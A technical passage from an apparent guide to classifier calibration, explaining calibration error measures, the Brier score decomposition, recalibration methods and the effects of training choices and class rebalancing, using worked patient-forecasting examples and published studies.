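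**The estimated cumulative calibration error (ECCE)** is based on the worst run of neighbouring scores. When the cases are sorted by score, the worst run is the one where outcome minus score adds up to the largest total, ignoring its sign. The ECCE is that total divided by the number of all n cases. In Hallenbeck's table, the worst run is everything from 40% upwards. Those forecasts add up to 30.7 rainy days, but there were 35, so the ECCE is 4.3/123, or 0.035.

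The scaled form divides the ECCE by

σ = (1/n) √[Σ s(1 − s)]

which is the standard deviation of the overall event rate if the scores are right. For Hallenbeck this gives 0.87. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that a calibrated model averages about 1.60 in large samples. (With only nine distinct forecasts the average would be somewhat lower.)

The plain ECCE measures how large the miscalibration is, and the scaled form measures how strong the evidence for it is, as *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) explains. With scores near 0.5, an ECCE of 0.05 would be 20σ for a model tested on about 40,000 cases, but only 2σ for one tested on about 400, where the result could easily be chance. The ECCE can understate miscalibration that keeps changing direction along the scale, because the errors cancel over long runs and short runs contain too few cases to add up to much.

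**Smooth ECE**, proposed by Błasiok and Nakkiran, spreads each case's outcome minus score over neighbouring scores with a bell-shaped weight, then adds up the absolute size of the result along the whole scale. The method automatically uses the bell width that equals the resulting error. The accompanying plot doesn't show how informative the scores are. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that this omission made it hard to choose between two recalibration methods.

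### Rewarding the less informative forecaster

If Hallenbeck had replaced every forecast with their average, 39%, his ECE would have fallen from 0.049 to 0.032.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that, for ECE, smooth ECE and several related measures, replacing all the scores with their average never raises the error in any sample. In their extreme example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports each one exactly has an unbinned ECE of at least 1/3, since no two scores are the same, while one who always says 0.5 has an ECE close to 0 in a large sample.

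Theorists now want a calibration measure to be complete, sound and truthful. If it is complete, the error of a calibrated model vanishes as the sample grows, and if it is sound, the error of a miscalibrated model doesn't. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) defines both properties in terms of the expected error. A truthful measure rewards honest probabilities, as a proper score does. But proper scores are neither complete nor sound, as *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) points out. For example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster of fair coin tosses has a Brier score of 0.25 however many tosses there are.

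Hartline and colleagues designed a measure with all three properties, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). For each possible point that cuts the score scale in two, it adds up score minus outcome on each side, squares the two totals, adds the squares and divides by n², where n is the number of cases. The ATB is the average of these results over all cutting points. Its expected value is the error the scores would have against the true probabilities, plus a noise term, Σ p(1 − p) / n², where p is the true probability of each case. The noise term doesn't depend on the scores, so no forecaster can reduce it by hiding information.

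The model with the lowest ECE may be the least informative, so a low ECE is a poor reason to choose one model over another. A proper score avoids this problem. The ATB can be used to compare calibration alone, provided that all the models are tested on the same cases.

### Groups of different sizes

Groups, however, contain different cases, and usually different numbers of them. With 20 people per bin in one group and 2,000 in another, the small group's ECE will be about ten times higher even if the model is perfectly calibrated for both. Groups of equal size can also have different amounts of chance error if their base rates differ, because the expected gap is about 0.24/√m near a score of 0.1, compared with 0.4/√m near 0.5.

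In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023), Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues trained models to detect malignant skin lesions on a Brazilian set of 2,298 photographs, with about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned cases. Over 25 splits of the data, the models' discrimination did not differ significantly between the groups, but several calibration measures, including ECE, appeared to favour light-skinned patients. These differences disappeared when the researchers cut the light-skinned test group to the size of the dark-skinned one.

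Smaller samples also make real differences harder to detect, so this alone doesn't prove that the gap was spurious. The researchers therefore simulated a million cases with known probabilities. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, the ECE was significantly higher on a tenth of the test set than on all of it. The effect faded as they made the scores worse. So recalibrated models, which have little real error left, are the most likely to show false gaps between groups.

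Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, recommend comparing groups by a debiased error, which squares the gap in each bin and subtracts an estimate of the part due to chance. In their simulations, this measure with a flexible number of bins depended less on sample size than the alternatives they tried.

The measures from the previous sections still depend on group size. For a calibrated group of n people with scores near 0.5, the plain ECCE averages about 0.8/√n and the noise term of the ATB is about 0.25/n, so both are higher in small groups. The scaled ECCE is instead higher in the larger of two equally miscalibrated groups, because the larger group provides more evidence of miscalibration.

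Even an unbiased measure can give results too uncertain to compare groups when there is little data. Petersen and colleagues applied theirs to predictions of reoffending among young people in Catalonia. The data covered 4,652 people, a fifth of them in the test set, and 41 overlapping groups with at least 100 test cases each. The results for the small groups were so uncertain that reliable statements about fairness were nearly impossible. With a far larger dataset on depression, they could show that the model was clearly better calibrated for some groups than for others.

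### Testing whether two groups' curves differ

The simplest approach is the bootstrap. A computer draws people from one group at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the measure. It does this hundreds of times, and the middle 95% of the results form an interval. Petersen and colleagues recommend reporting such an interval for every group, along with the curves.

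Bootstrapping the plain ECE works poorly because resampling adds a second round of chance error to a number that is already too high. It works better for quantities that can be positive or negative, such as the calibration intercept or the height of the curve at a score of 0.2. Checking whether two groups' intervals overlap is a poor way to judge the difference between them. If both groups have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the difference is 3.9 times that standard error, but 2.8 times is enough for significance. It is better to bootstrap the difference itself and check whether its interval contains 0.

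Another option is a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and checks how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. In *meval*, a toolbox for comparing subgroups, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) divide each difference by its standard error before making this comparison, and use a stricter significance threshold when testing many groups. They also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results.

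Some methods search for the groups automatically. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) looks for characteristics, such as age, along which observed and predicted risks are distributed differently. However, its test checks only whether the two are proportional, so a model that predicted twice the true risk for everyone would pass.

A likelihood-ratio test instead compares groups using the logistic regression that gives the calibration intercept and slope. The intercept test fixes the slope at 1 and compares a model with one shared intercept to a model with a separate intercept for each group. The second model always fits at least as well, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. If the groups have the same intercept, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree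 of freedom than there are groups. The slope test starts with separate intercepts and adds separate slopes, so that a difference in intercepts isn't mistaken for a difference in slopes.

Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) used these tests in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*. Their data covered 50,356 American heart transplant recipients, and the models predicted death within a year. They trained the models on transplants from 2000 to 2016, tuned them on those from 2017 to 2019, and tested them on 9,255 recipients from 2020 to 2022, of whom 859 died. Their main aim was to turn five existing models into nomograms, charts that let a doctor add up a patient's risk by hand. The five models, four nomograms of each, and three further models for comparison gave 28 sets of predictions. They tested the intercept and slope of each set by sex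 and by race or ethnic group, for a total of 112 tests.

Three of the 112 tests had a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce five or six. Pigot and colleagues conclude that no nomogram showed a difference in calibration between groups. Two of the results still deserve some attention, those for the intercept of IMPACT, a published risk score, by race or ethnic group (p = 0.002) and by sex (p = 0.004). Chance would produce fewer than one p-value that small on average, and IMPACT is the only one of the five original models that uses race and sex to predict risk.

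The third result shows that such tests can detect little when deaths are few. One of the comparison models had a slope of 0.83 for White recipients and 0.40 for Black recipients. This difference is very large, but its p-value was 0.017, which would not be significant after correction for 112 tests. The "Other" category had 54 deaths, too few to support any conclusion.

A model can also be similarly calibrated across groups and still be poorly calibrated. All five original models predicted too many deaths overall, and actual deaths were 64% to 88% of the number predicted. Every model's AUROC was lower for Black recipients than for White recipients, by 0.030 to 0.069.

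## Why can accuracy rise while calibration stays the same?

Calibration and ranking do not always improve together, as in the heart transplant models, because a calibrated probability only has to be correct given the information used to make it. A forecaster who gets more information and uses it correctly will separate the cases better, but cannot reduce calibration error if the old forecast was already calibrated.

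### Three calibrated forecasts for the same patients

Suppose 1,000 patients leave hospital. Half of them have a 0.9 risk of returning within a month and half have a 0.1 risk, so 450 of the high-risk patients return and 50 of the low-risk ones. Three forecasters know different amounts about them:

- Ann knows only that half of all patients return, so she gives everyone 0.5.
- Ben has a test for high risk that is right three times in four. It comes out positive for 375 high-risk and 125 low-risk patients. Of these 500, 350 return (0.9 × 375 + 0.1 × 125), so he gives them 0.7. By the same reasoning he gives the other 500 patients 0.3.
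- Cara knows which patients are high-risk, and gives them 0.9 and the others 0.1.

All three are perfectly calibrated. Half of Ann's patients return, as do 70% of the patients Ben gives 0.7 and 90% of those Cara gives 0.9.

But their AUROCs are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. Ben gives his higher score to 70% of returning patients and 30% of the others. In a random pair of one returning patient and one other patient, the returning patient therefore has the higher score with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the two tie with probability 0.42. AUROC counts each tie as half, so Ben's is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 also rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, and the Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21 to 0.09.

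Dan knows as much as Cara but exaggerates, giving each patient a score of either 0.99 or 0.01. He ranks the patients in the same order as she does, so his AUROC is still 0.90 and his accuracy 90%. But only 90% of the patients he scores at 0.99 return, and his Brier score is 0.0981, which is 0.0081 worse than Cara's.

### Calibration error and refinement error

The Brier score splits exactly into a part for calibration and a part for everything else. Write S for the score, Y for the outcome, C for the observed frequency among cases with score S, and E for the average over all cases. Then

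E(S − Y)² = E(S − C)² + E[C(1 − C)].

To see why, we can write S − Y as (S − C) + (C − Y). Squaring this gives (S − C)², (C − Y)² and a cross term, 2(S − C)(C − Y). Among cases that share one score, S − C is constant and C − Y averages 0 because C is their average outcome, so the cross term averages 0. A share C of these cases are positive, with (C − Y)² equal to (1 − C)², and the remaining 1 − C are negative, with (C − Y)² equal to C². The average of (C − Y)² is therefore C(1 − C)² + (1 − C)C², which simplifies to C(1 − C).

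E(S − C)² is the calibration error, and it is 0 only if the scores match the frequencies. E[C(1 − C)] is the refinement error, which is small when the frequencies are close to 0 or 1. For Dan, C is 0.9 or 0.1, so his calibration error is 0.09² = 0.0081 and his refinement error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the same as Cara's.

Other proper scores split in the same way. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves this for outcomes with any finite number of categories, extending an older result for yes-or-no outcomes. But the sizes of the two parts depend on the score. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Cara's average log score is 0.325, all of it refinement error, and Dan's exaggeration adds 0.144. The same mistake therefore makes the Brier score 9% worse and the log score 44% worse.

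*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes the two parts in terms of relabelling, which means replacing each score with another number, the same one for every case that had that score. Refinement error is the error that remains after the best possible relabelling, and calibration error is the amount that relabelling removes. The best relabelling always replaces S with C. Dan can reach Cara's Brier score by relabelling 0.99 as 0.9 and 0.01 as 0.1. Ann can't improve her Brier score this way, because she could only replace 0.5 with some other number for everyone.

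In their 2020 paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues split the Brier scores of four methods for forecasting rain in Niamey, using the isotonic curve to estimate C. They report how much each method's recalibrated forecasts improve on the base rate's Brier score of 0.244. Subtracting that improvement from 0.244 gives the refinement error.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
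|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre ensemble | 0.066 | 0.200 | 0.266 |
| Reference forecast from climatology | 0.022 | 0.212 | 0.234 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.018 | 0.214 | 0.232 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.017 | 0.188 | 0.206 |

(The last row is off by 0.001 because of rounding.) The ensemble separated wet days from dry ones slightly better than the climatology forecast did, but its calibration was so poor that its Brier score was worse than climatology's, and even worse than the score from forecasting the base rate every day. With only 86 days of data, the small differences in refinement could easily be due to chance, but the ensemble's calibration error was three times as large as any other.

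### Information that the score leaves out

Ben's refinement error of 0.21 has two causes. His test confuses some high-risk patients with low-risk ones, and even a patient whose risk is known exactly may or may not return. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate the two. Write Q for the frequency of the event among cases that are alike in every available fact, not just in their score. Then

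E[C(1 − C)] = E(C − Q)² + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The grouping loss, E(C − Q)², is the information lost by the score. It is the variance of the true risk among cases with the same score, averaged over all scores. E[Q(1 − Q)] is the irreducible uncertainty.

Among the patients to whom Ben gives 0.7, three quarters have a risk of 0.9 and one quarter have a risk of 0.1. The squared distances from 0.7 are 0.04 and 0.36, and their average across these patients is 0.12. The average is the same for the patients to whom he gives 0.3.

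| Forecaster | Scores | AUROC | Calibration error | Information lost | Irreducible uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Cara | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Dan | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0981 |

The uncertainty is irreducible only given the available facts. If a new blood test could show which high-risk patients will return, part of the 0.09 would instead count as information missing from Cara's scores.

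A calibration curve can't show lost information, even when the loss is easy to fix. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that has a confidence of 0.8 in every answer. It is right 80% of the time, and all its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. It is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who looked at the questions could predict every mistake. If its confidence had been 0.9, correcting this to 0.8 would have reduced the mean squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is all lost information. Changing the score can't recover it, because every answer would still have the same score.

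Information can also be lost without any effect on accuracy. Suppose half the patients with a predicted risk of 0.7 have a true risk of 0.6 and the other half have a true risk of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, "will return" is the best guess for all of them, so knowing which patients are in which half would not improve accuracy. It would still help a doctor who wanted to call the patients at highest risk first. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses a similar example to show that a calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy can still give individuals the wrong probabilities.

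They also looked for lost information in real neural networks. Because the true risks are unknown, they could only estimate the minimum amount lost. They took cases with similar confidence scores, used a decision tree to divide them into regions based on the network's internal representation, and compared how often the network was right in each region. If accuracy differs between regions by more than chance would explain, the score is missing information that the representation contains.

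The researchers tested 15 image classifiers on 30,000 pictures in unusual styles, such as paintings, tattoos and origami. Most of the classifiers lost substantial information, and recalibration didn't help. One network, ConvNeXt, was well calibrated overall after recalibration but strongly overconfident about some kinds of picture and underconfident about others. The researchers found little or no loss on the standard test photographs. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with a loss on topics new to it but no sign of one on the topics it had trained on.

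### New information and corrected mistakes

Ann, Ben and Cara are all calibrated because a forecast that is the correct probability given some information is always calibrated, whatever that information is. The cases with a forecast of 0.7 illustrate Bröcker's short proof. They may differ in what the forecaster knew about them, but for each kind of case the event happens 70% of the time, since otherwise 0.7 would not be the correct probability. The event therefore happens 70% of the time for all of them together.

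If a forecaster learns something new and moves from one correct probability to another, the calibration error is 0 before and after, and all of the improvement is in refinement. According to Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, the Brier score falls by the mean squared change in the forecast. When Ann learns Ben's test results, each of her forecasts changes by 0.2, so the Brier score falls by 0.04. When Ben learns what Cara knows, three quarters of his forecasts change by 0.2 and a quarter change by 0.6, so the Brier score falls by 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.12.

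AUROC can't fall either. Ranking cases by their correct probability gives the highest possible hit rate at every false alarm rate, so it can't do worse than the old ranking, which ignores the new information. This holds for any added fact, including a first name added to a surname in a model that predicts race.

This assumes that the forecaster uses the new information correctly. A model may instead learn chance patterns from it, which can make its calibration worse. Bröcker also points out that different proper scores may rank two forecasters differently if neither knows everything the other knows. If their forecasts are miscalibrated, poor calibration may outweigh better information, as it did for the Niamey ensemble.

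Unlike adding information, correcting a mistake can improve calibration and discrimination together. Suppose Cara's clerk reverses the predictions for a tenth of the patients, giving 0.1 to 50 high-risk patients and 0.9 to 50 low-risk patients. Of the 500 patients at 0.9, 450 are high-risk and 50 are low-risk, so 410 return, or 82%. Of the 500 at 0.1, 18% return. The calibration error is 0.08² = 0.0064, the refinement error is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476, and the AUROC is 0.82.

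Fixing the entries brings the calibration error to 0 and the AUROC back to 0.90. Changing every prediction of 0.9 to 0.82 and every prediction of 0.1 to 0.18 would also bring the calibration error to 0, but the AUROC would stay at 0.82 because 100 patients would still be in the wrong score group.

### Why recalibration can't change AUROC

Recalibration adjusts scores to match observed frequencies, using a function fitted on held-out data. If that function is strictly increasing, AUROC stays the same, as it did when we doubled the six patients' scores. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* and *proxymate*, both from 2026, include short proofs of this.

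Take any pair of one positive case with score a and one negative case with score b. There are three possibilities:

- If a > b, then h(a) > h(b), so the pair still counts as 1.
- If a = b, then h(a) = h(b), so it still counts as ½.
- If a < b, then h(a) < h(b), so it still counts as 0.

AUROC stays the same because it is the average over all such pairs, and none of them has changed. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) notes, however, that the Brier score may rise, fall or stay the same. If a model ranks cases poorly, the remedy is new features, retraining or a different model, according to *proxymate* (2026).

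The proof requires applying the same function to every case. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) fitted a separate function for each of several tasks. Strictly increasing functions left all 140 single-task AUROCs exactly unchanged, and functions that created ties changed them by at most about 0.0005. But different functions can change the order of two cases from different tasks, so an AUROC computed across all tasks may rise or fall.

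Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores also leaves refinement error unchanged, because the same cases still share a score. But refinement error, unlike AUROC, doesn't depend on the order of the scores. If Cara swapped her labels, giving 0.1 to every high-risk patient and 0.9 to every low-risk one, her AUROC would be 0.10. Her refinement error would still be 0.09, because her scores would separate the two kinds of patient as well as before. The swap would show up in her calibration error, which would be 0.64. Relabelling could raise her AUROC to 0.90, but only by reversing the order of the scores.

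### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

**Platt scaling** fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's output. John Platt introduced it in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose output x can be any number and isn't a probability. The new probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)),

with a and b chosen to make the observed outcomes as likely as possible. If x is the log odds of an existing score, this is the same formula that gives the calibration intercept and slope, with a as the intercept and b as the slope. It is strictly increasing whenever b is positive, so it can't change the AUROC.

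**Temperature scaling** fits only one number, the temperature T. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* proposed it in 2017 for networks that had become more accurate but worse calibrated, and found that it was often the most effective method. With two classes, it divides the log odds by T. Dan's odds are 99 to 1 and should be 9 to 1, so he needs a temperature of ln 99 / ln 9, or about 2.09.

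Berta and colleagues prove that temperature scaling removes all calibration error if the two classes are equally common and the predicted log odds in the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, centred at equal distances on either side of 0. Temperature scaling can't correct scores that are too low across the whole scale, like those of the ovarian tumour model ADNEX. A temperature above 1 raises a score of 0.1 but lowers a score of 0.6, and no temperature changes a score of 0.5. Platt scaling can raise all the scores because it has an intercept.

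With three or more classes, temperature scaling keeps the classes in the same order for each case, so the top choice doesn't change. But it can change how cases rank by their probability for a given class. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The first case's probability for the first class stays at 0.50, while the second case's rises from 0.48 to 0.63, so the second case now ranks higher. *Beyond ECE* (2026) explains that any rescaling of this kind can change a class's AUROC, because the rescaled probability depends on the scores of the other classes.

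**Isotonic regression** replaces each score with its value on the CORP calibration curve, which is computed with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It can correct errors of many more shapes than the other two methods can. However, it creates ties between cases whose different scores fall on the same flat stretch of the curve.

Ties can change the AUROC. In the earlier example of the algorithm, the five cases had scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and those at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 were positive. Five of the six pairs of a positive and a negative case are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. The algorithm gives the cases at 0.3 and 0.4 the same value, so the one wrong pair becomes a tie, which counts as half, and the AUROC rises to 5.5/6, or 0.92.

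On the data used for fitting, isotonic regression never lowers the AUROC. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, prove that the new ROC curve is the convex hull of the old one, which replaces every dent with a straight line, so the area underneath stays the same or grows. On new data, some of the pairs that become tied will have been in the right order, so the AUROC may fall. When Manokhin tested Venn–Abers calibration, a method built on isotonic regression, AUROC fell by 0.6% to 0.7% on average for the three models he reports in detail.

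If the event's true frequency falls anywhere as the score rises, recalibrating with a function that never decreases also loses information. Suppose three equally common scores, from lowest to highest, have true frequencies of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. Isotonic regression assigns 0.5 to both of the upper scores, which is calibrated but adds about 0.007 to the refinement error. Dey and colleagues call this the pooling gap.

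Isotonic regression also needs plenty of data. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that if the function is fitted on fresh data, the ECE goes to zero as the sample grows. The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks slowly, roughly as one over the sixth root of the number of cases, so halving it takes more than 64 times as many cases. In practice the error may shrink faster.

Any recalibration function fitted to limited data can make predictions worse. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated two credit risk models on a German dataset, using a smoothed function that never decreases. The log score on test cases improved from 0.73 to 0.55 for a logistic regression, but worsened from 0.52 to 0.63 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

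### The four combinations

A change to a forecast can improve or worsen discrimination and calibration in any combination. The 1,000 patients provide an example of each combination.

| Discrimination | Calibration | Change | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Cara corrects the clerk's entries | 0.82 → 0.90 | 0.0064 → 0 | 0.154 → 0.090 |
| Better | Worse | Dan's forecasts replace Ben's | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0 → 0.0081 | 0.210 → 0.098 |
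| Worse | Better | Ann's forecasts replace Dan's | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.0081 → 0 | 0.098 → 0.250 |
| Worse | Worse | The clerk enters a tenth of patients backwards | 0.90 → 0.82 | 0 → 0.0064 | 0.090 → 0.154 |

In all four rows, the Brier score improves as the AUROC rises, but only because the calibration errors are small. If Dan had forecast 0.9999 and 0.0001 and we had used the log score, replacing his forecasts with Ann's would have improved the score from 0.92 to 0.69.

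Real models also come in all four kinds. Manokhin ranked his 21 classifiers on 30 prediction tasks by AUROC and by the Z statistic, then split each ranking at the median.

| | Better calibrated | Worse calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Better AUROC** | 6 models, including CatBoost and random forest | 5 models, including XGBoost and LightGBM |
| **Worse AUROC** | 5 models, including logistic regression and the base rate | 5 models, including naive Bayes and nearest neighbours |

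These labels are relative, because a median split always puts about half of the models on each side. Still, the base-rate forecast had the best average calibration rank of all 21 and the worst average AUROC rank.

Manokhin concludes that discrimination is the hard part and that calibration can be fixed afterwards. His results for XGBoost and CatBoost, two similar models that add up many small decision trees, support this only where there is a real calibration error to fix. XGBoost was significantly miscalibrated in 97% of tests, and Venn–Abers calibration improved its Brier score by 5% on average. CatBoost was already much better calibrated, and the same treatment made its Brier score 2% worse.

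## Which modelling choices improve one and harm the other?

The details of how people build and train a model can matter as much as its type, as XGBoost and CatBoost show. Some choices damage calibration but barely change the ranking, while others improve calibration but make the ranking worse.

### Training for longer

Developers usually check a neural network on separate validation data after each epoch (one pass over the training data) and keep the version with the best log score. Berta and colleagues split this score into calibration error and refinement error and found that the two reach their lowest points at different epochs, so the version developers keep is a compromise that is best on neither. With photographs, calibration error usually reaches its minimum first, then rises while refinement error is still falling.

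The cause is that a large network can learn to classify its training data almost perfectly. Take a network with two classes that has the same confidence c in every answer and is right in a share a of cases. Its average log score is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c),

which is lowest when c = a. On the training data a is 1, so the score keeps improving as c approaches 1, and further training pushes c in that direction. On new data the network may be right only 95% of the time. A confidence of 0.95 would then give a log score of 0.20, while 0.999 gives 0.35. The network makes the same mistakes as before but is far too sure of itself. Meanwhile, it may still be learning features that help it to tell new cases apart, which is why refinement can go on improving.

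Logistic regression has the same problem in a simpler form. It computes the log odds as a weighted sum of the facts about a case, so doubling every weight doubles the log odds and leaves the ranking unchanged. If some set of weights separates the training data perfectly, doubling those weights always improves the training score, so no finite weights are best. Berta and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this model, the scores are calibrated only when the model's confidence, which depends on the size of the weights, equals its expertise, which depends only on their proportions. Training doesn't force the two to be equal. When only a few of the facts are informative, the order of the two minima tends to reverse, with refinement error reaching its minimum before calibration error.

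Their remedy is to "refine, then calibrate". After each epoch, the developer fits temperature scaling on the validation data and records the resulting log score. Because temperature scaling removes most of the calibration error, this score mainly reflects refinement. The developer keeps the model from the epoch with the lowest score and applies temperature scaling to it.

Berta and colleagues tested this with two image networks on three standard small-image datasets, training each network ten times on each dataset for 300 epochs. The table gives the average log score on test images. Both columns include temperature scaling at the end, so they differ only in the choice of epoch.

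| Pictures | Network | Epoch with best log score | Refine, then calibrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gain is about 3% on CIFAR-100 and almost nothing on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. The method also helped on most of 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 rows, but results on smaller ones were too noisy to show whether it helped. It adds little work, since many developers already apply temperature scaling.

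*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* raised concern about overconfident networks in 2017, but later work suggests the problem is less general. According to the studies that Berta and colleagues review, newer designs such as transformers are often well calibrated without any correction, especially if they see a very large dataset only once, which gives them little opportunity to memorise examples. But fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset) usually takes several epochs, or passes through the data, and can make them overconfident.

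### Penalising confidence

Developers can also try to prevent overconfidence during training. Label smoothing, for example, trains a network to give the right class a probability slightly below 1 and spread the rest among the other classes.

Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, tested how label smoothing affects discrimination. Their AUROC treats the network's right answers as positives and its wrong answers as negatives, so it measures how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, label smoothing reduced the ECE from 0.048 to 0.039 and slightly raised accuracy, but it also lowered the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.76. Someone who used the network's confidence to decide which pictures a person should check would catch far fewer of its mistakes with label smoothing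 than without it.

The penalty lowers the confidence of all answers and narrows the gap in confidence between right and wrong ones. It doesn't always improve calibration. With a ResNet-50 network on the same pictures, the ECE rose from 0.027 to 0.038 and the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.73. The AUROC fell much less on ImageNet, from 0.87 to 0.85. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because the network had not memorised ImageNet. Its accuracy on the training pictures was 78%, compared with over 99% on CIFAR-10.

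This trade-off is avoidable. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) train a network in two stages. The first stage teaches it to represent pictures of the same class similarly and pictures of different classes differently. The second trains a classifier on those representations, with an ordinary calibration penalty. They compared ten existing methods with and without the first stage on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes are rare. AUROC improved in all ten and ECE improved in eight, but with mixup, a method that trains on blends of two pictures, ECE rose from 0.061 to 0.188. On the ordinary version of CIFAR-100, both measures improved in seven of ten.

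### Rebalancing rare outcomes

If only 4% of patients have a disease, a good model may never give anyone a risk above 50%, so with a 50% threshold it flags nobody. Many researchers respond by rebalancing the training data until half of the cases are positive. They can copy positive cases at random (oversampling), discard negative cases at random (undersampling), or create new positive cases that lie between existing ones (SMOTE).

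Rebalancing trains the model on the wrong base rate. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 people, 400 of whom have a disease. Oversampling includes each positive case 24 times, to match the 9,600 people without the disease. A group of 100 similar people, 10 of whom have the disease, then supplies 240 positive cases and 90 negative ones, so the model predicts a risk of 73% for people whose real risk is 10%.

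If the base rate is π, rebalancing the training data to equal numbers of cases and non-cases multiplies everyone's predicted odds by (1 − π)/π, which is 24 in this example, where π is 4%. A real risk of 1% is predicted as 20%, and a real risk of 4% as 50%. Everyone stays in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, but the calibration intercept moves from 0 to ln(π/(1 − π)), or −3.18 here.

In *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues measured the effect of rebalancing training data across ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They retrained several types of model, including logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks, changing only the balance of the training data and keeping the real base rates in the test data. The median AUROC fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE, though the change for undersampling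 was not statistically significant. The median Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

The simple formula predicts many of their results closely. The table shows four of their models before and after oversampling.

| Event and model | Base rate | Intercept by the formula | Intercept measured | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.27 | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.027 → 0.162 |
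| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.08 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.089 → 0.201 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.71 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.098 → 0.173 |
| Survival of sepsis, gradient boosting | 92.6% | 2.53 | 2.53 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.067 → 0.225 |

The sepsis model predicts survival, which is common, so rebalancing made its probabilities too low instead of too high. All four models had better Brier scores than a forecast of the base rate for everyone before oversampling, and much worse scores than that forecast afterwards. For undiagnosed diabetes, predicting a 4% risk for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.038.

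SMOTE can also harm the ranking, because the synthetic patients it creates may have combinations of features that no real patient has. In predictions of undiagnosed diabetes, SMOTE lowered the AUROC of a system called AutoGluon from 0.84 to 0.73 and its calibration slope from 0.98 to 0.17.

In one case, rebalancing by undersampling improved the ranking. It raised a random forest's AUROC for low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91, but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. In another unusual case, SMOTE improved the Brier score of a model of cardiovascular death from 0.201 to 0.176. However, the original model was a poor baseline because its intercept was −3.30, about what rebalancing would produce.

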